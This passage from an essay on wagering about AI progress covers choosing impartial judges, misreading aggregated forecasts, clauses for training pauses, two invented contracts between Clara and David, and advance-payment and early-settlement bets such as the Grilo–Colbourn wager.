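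A judge should have no stake in the result. One person who accepted the 2022 benchmark bet asked whether Barnett wanted to propose an arbiter. Under the published terms for the dishwashing robot, the bettors would instead ask the first author of the paper or video whether the robot met the conditions. That person would know the robot well but also have good reason to say yes. For questions of taste, judges who don't know about the bet would be better, and there should be an odd number of them because, as the ten raters showed, an even number can easily tie.

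Even a clear win may not settle the argument behind a bet. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but objected to the suggestion that AI had mastered the general skill. Alexander himself found that 4o still failed when he asked for more objects and details in a single picture.

### Forecasts of what judges will decide

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Chen that year. The final forecast was 90%, but the question resolved to no. Forecasters had to predict both how good the models would become and how strict Chen would be, and many probably thought mainly about the models.

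The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in a 2025 report on its LEAP panel. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked which scenario would best match the world by the end of 2030. No official statistic can answer this, so the institute asked the panellists to predict what percentage of them would choose each scenario in December 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

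A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that 25% of the panel will choose rapid progress. Another sees a 30% chance that 60% will choose it and a 70% chance that only 10% will, which also averages 25% (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10). With three scenarios, the most popular must get at least a third of the votes, so the first expert gives rapid progress no chance of being the most popular, while the second gives it 30%. Someone who read the original report and offered odds of 77 to 23 against rapid progress would have been using a probability the experts never gave.

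### What to do about a pause

One person willing to take the 2030 side of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet proposed an extra condition that would void the bet if there was evidence that the major AI companies had deliberately slowed down. A commenter asked whether OpenAI's seven months of testing GPT-4 before release already counted, and whether one company was enough. The proposer was unsure, because OpenAI had developed the model quickly and then released it slowly.

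The events of 2026 would have made this argument much worse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models after a security incident, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. Read literally, the 2022 condition would have cancelled a bet with more than three years left to run because one company paused for two weeks.

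The condition could also hurt the person it was meant to protect. Companies are most likely to pause when their systems have become alarmingly capable, which is when someone with short timelines is about to win. Suppose this person gives a milestone a 60% chance, and in a third of those cases a short pause comes first but does not prevent it. If no pauses happen otherwise, the condition cancels the bet in 20 cases out of 100 and leaves 40 wins and 40 losses. The chance of winning a bet that still stands is then only 50%, so a bet at even odds that looked profitable would only break even on average.

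If AI companies pause training, extending the deadline is fairer than cancelling the bet. The contract can name the companies and add the length of the pause to the deadline if at least two of them stop training new models for more than 90 days. It should also state that a pause has no effect once AI has reached the milestone.

### Two contracts for one disagreement

Clara and David are invented. Clara thinks that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to take over most of the work that freelancers do on computers. David thinks that it will still fail at most of it. They each stake $1,000. Their first contract uses the 240 freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index:

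1. Clara wins if one AI system completes at least half of the original 240 projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.
2. The system may use any software, but no human help. Its total running cost must be below what the freelancers charged.
3. The Center for AI Safety or Scale AI must run the test. If neither tests a new system in the second half of 2028, Clara and David share the cost of having three professionals judge a random sample of 50 projects.
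4. A result does not count if the developer or the test's makers have said publicly that the system trained on the projects.
5. The system must exist by 31 December 2028, and the result must be public by 31 March 2029. Clara wins as soon as a qualifying result appears.
6. Eva settles disputes, and Felix replaces her if she cannot.
7. If two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stop training new models for more than 90 days, both dates move back by the length of the pause. If nobody can run the test, both sides keep their money.

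Their second contract uses revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic booked about $27 billion between them in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate, so a threshold of $300 billion requires sales to grow by a factor of 2.8:

1. Clara wins if OpenAI and Anthropic together book at least $300 billion for the calendar year 2028, in 2026 dollars, adjusted by the US consumer price index.
2. The audited annual accounts decide. If a company has not published any, Clara and David use the total for the year that it has announced under its own name. Run rates and anonymous reports do not count.
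3. Where a company records the full price of sales through cloud partners, they subtract the partners' share as shown in its accounts.
4. Revenue from businesses that either company buys after 2026 does not count if the accounts list it separately.
5. A pause in training changes nothing, because the companies can go on selling their existing models.
6. Eva and Felix judge this contract too. If either company's figure is still missing on 30 June 2029, both sides keep their money.

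The contracts can go wrong in different ways:

| What happens | Benchmark contract | Revenue contract |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most freelance work, but competition makes it very cheap | Clara wins | Clara may lose |
| AI fails at most projects, but companies buy a lot of programming help | David wins | David may lose |
| Customers switch to Google or to free models | No effect | David is more likely to win |
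| A developer trains on very similar projects | Clara may win too easily | Little effect |
| A recession cuts spending on software | Little effect | David is more likely to win |
| The test's makers run out of money | A small sample decides | No effect |

The small sample is the weakest part of the first contract. A system that could complete 57% of all 240 projects would still complete fewer than half of a random sample of 50 about one time in ten. Clara and David could reduce this risk by paying to have more projects judged, but that might cost more than the stakes.

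They should choose the benchmark contract because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, and because that contract's main faults affect only close results. The revenue contract could easily reward the wrong person even if both companies published perfect accounts. It would suit two people who agreed about AI's abilities but disagreed about how much customers would pay for them.

### Paying someone who expects money to lose its value

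Clara may also wonder what $2,000 will be worth if she is right. Several critics of the 2022 offer pointed out that money is useless to the dead and may matter little in a world that AI has made very rich. One of them added that staking $1,500 to win $500 earns only 33% over almost eight years. Shares growing at 5% a year would earn about 46%, so if the bet required setting the stake aside, even someone certain to win would do better with an index fund.

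The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved the problem by reversing the order of payment. According to a commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, and Yudkowsky will pay Caplan if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. This lets Yudkowsky use the money while it still has value.

Suppose that someone receives 100 now and repays 200 if the event has not happened by the deadline. If *p* is the chance of the event, the expected repayment is (1 − *p*) × 200. Ignoring interest, the borrower breaks even when this equals 100, so *p* = 50%. But if 100 would have grown to 140 by the deadline, the right comparison is

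(1 − *p*) × 200 = 140, which gives *p* = 30%.

The person who pays in advance has the same limit. They give up 140 to receive 200 with a probability of 1 − *p*, so they should accept only if they think the event is less than 30% likely. A borrower who thinks the event is 31% likely has enough reason to accept, although the doubled repayment makes it look as if they consider it more likely than not.

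This calculation assumes that the borrower spends the money on something worthwhile before the event. A borrower who invests the 100 instead gains nothing if the world ends, and if it doesn't, owes 200 but has only 140.

Vasco Grilo made a bet of this type in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in catastrophe. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. The two men did not need to define AGI or catastrophe, because nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived or what caused a disaster.

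Grilo assumed that shares would grow by 5% a year above inflation, which would turn 100 into about 120 over the period. He therefore needed to receive at least 60% of the repayment on average (120/200), and he expected to receive 90% after allowing for the risk that Colbourn would not pay. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that the world would end before he had to repay. He also expected his own investments to more than double. If they do, he could come out ahead even without a catastrophe, so his acceptance of the bet does not prove that he considers one likely.

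Commenters asked why Colbourn had not taken out a loan instead. Doubling in 3.67 years amounts to interest of about 21% a year, on top of inflation. He replied that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate he would owe roughly €14,200 on €10,000 after the same period. He preferred the bet partly because the interest rate on such a loan could rise, but mainly because he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. This motive is reasonable for a campaigner, but it makes the terms a poor guide to his probabilities.

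Advance payment also creates a risk that the borrower will not repay. In the earlier example, if there is a 10% chance of default, the lender breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 0.9 × 200 = 140, so *p* must be below 22% instead of 30%. Having a third party hold the repayment would remove the risk, but the borrower could not then use that money, which defeats the purpose of paying in advance. Colbourn considered offering his house as security, but had heard that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. He relied mainly on his reputation. One commenter doubted that this was enough, since a person who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to protect his reputation beyond that time.

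Bettors can also stake a percentage of the wealth or influence each of them has on the settlement date, instead of a fixed sum, as *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines* discusses. This helps if AI makes everyone so rich that $1,000 means nothing, but not if a bettor expects to be dead by then.

### Settling before the event

Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts. Besiroglu had described the method in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), using a five-year period as the example. Two people bet on a distant event at agreed odds. When the period ends, each privately gives a trusted intermediary their current probability, and the intermediary announces both at once. Either bettor can then close the bet at the average of the two probabilities, and whoever was closer to that average at the start receives money from the other. To discourage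 lying, each must accept another substantial bet at the odds they just reported. In a comment, Besiroglu agreed that they should have to accept either side.

One commenter noticed a weakness in this method. Suppose Clara gives an event 80% and David gives it 45%, and they agree on a contract at 50% that would pay Clara $1,000 if the event happened. If neither has changed their mind two years later, their average is 62.5%, so David owes Clara $125 although nothing has happened. Besiroglu replied that the person who gets better odds has an advantage in any bet. That is true, but in an ordinary bet the event eventually decides who was right, whereas here David pays because he accepted odds close to his own belief. They could base the payment on the change in their average instead, but then each would have a reason to misstate their first probability.

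Tamay's critics preferred to bet on something other than the bettors' own beliefs. One suggested using changes in a forecast on a site such as Metaculus, if enough people took part to make it hard to manipulate. Another thought the two sides should work out which earlier events they disagreed about and bet on those.

An earlier event also makes ordinary payment more acceptable. Suppose that two people stake equal amounts, and that money will still be useful to the winner with probability *u*. A bettor who expects the event with probability *p* should accept only if

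*p* × *u* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *u*).

If a benchmark can settle the bet in 2028, and the bettor thinks *u* is 95%, they need a probability just above 51%. If the bet can't be settled until economic growth is measured in the late 2030s, and *u* has fallen to 50%, they need 67%. If *u* is 10%, they need 91%, and may refuse a bet on something they consider very likely.

Clara's benchmark contract could pay her the day somebody publishes a qualifying result, possibly in 2027. Her revenue contract cannot pay before early 2029, when the companies will have closed their accounts. An early measure does not help someone like Yudkowsky if he expects nothing unusual until the very end, because he would have no earlier event to bet on and would still need the money in advance.
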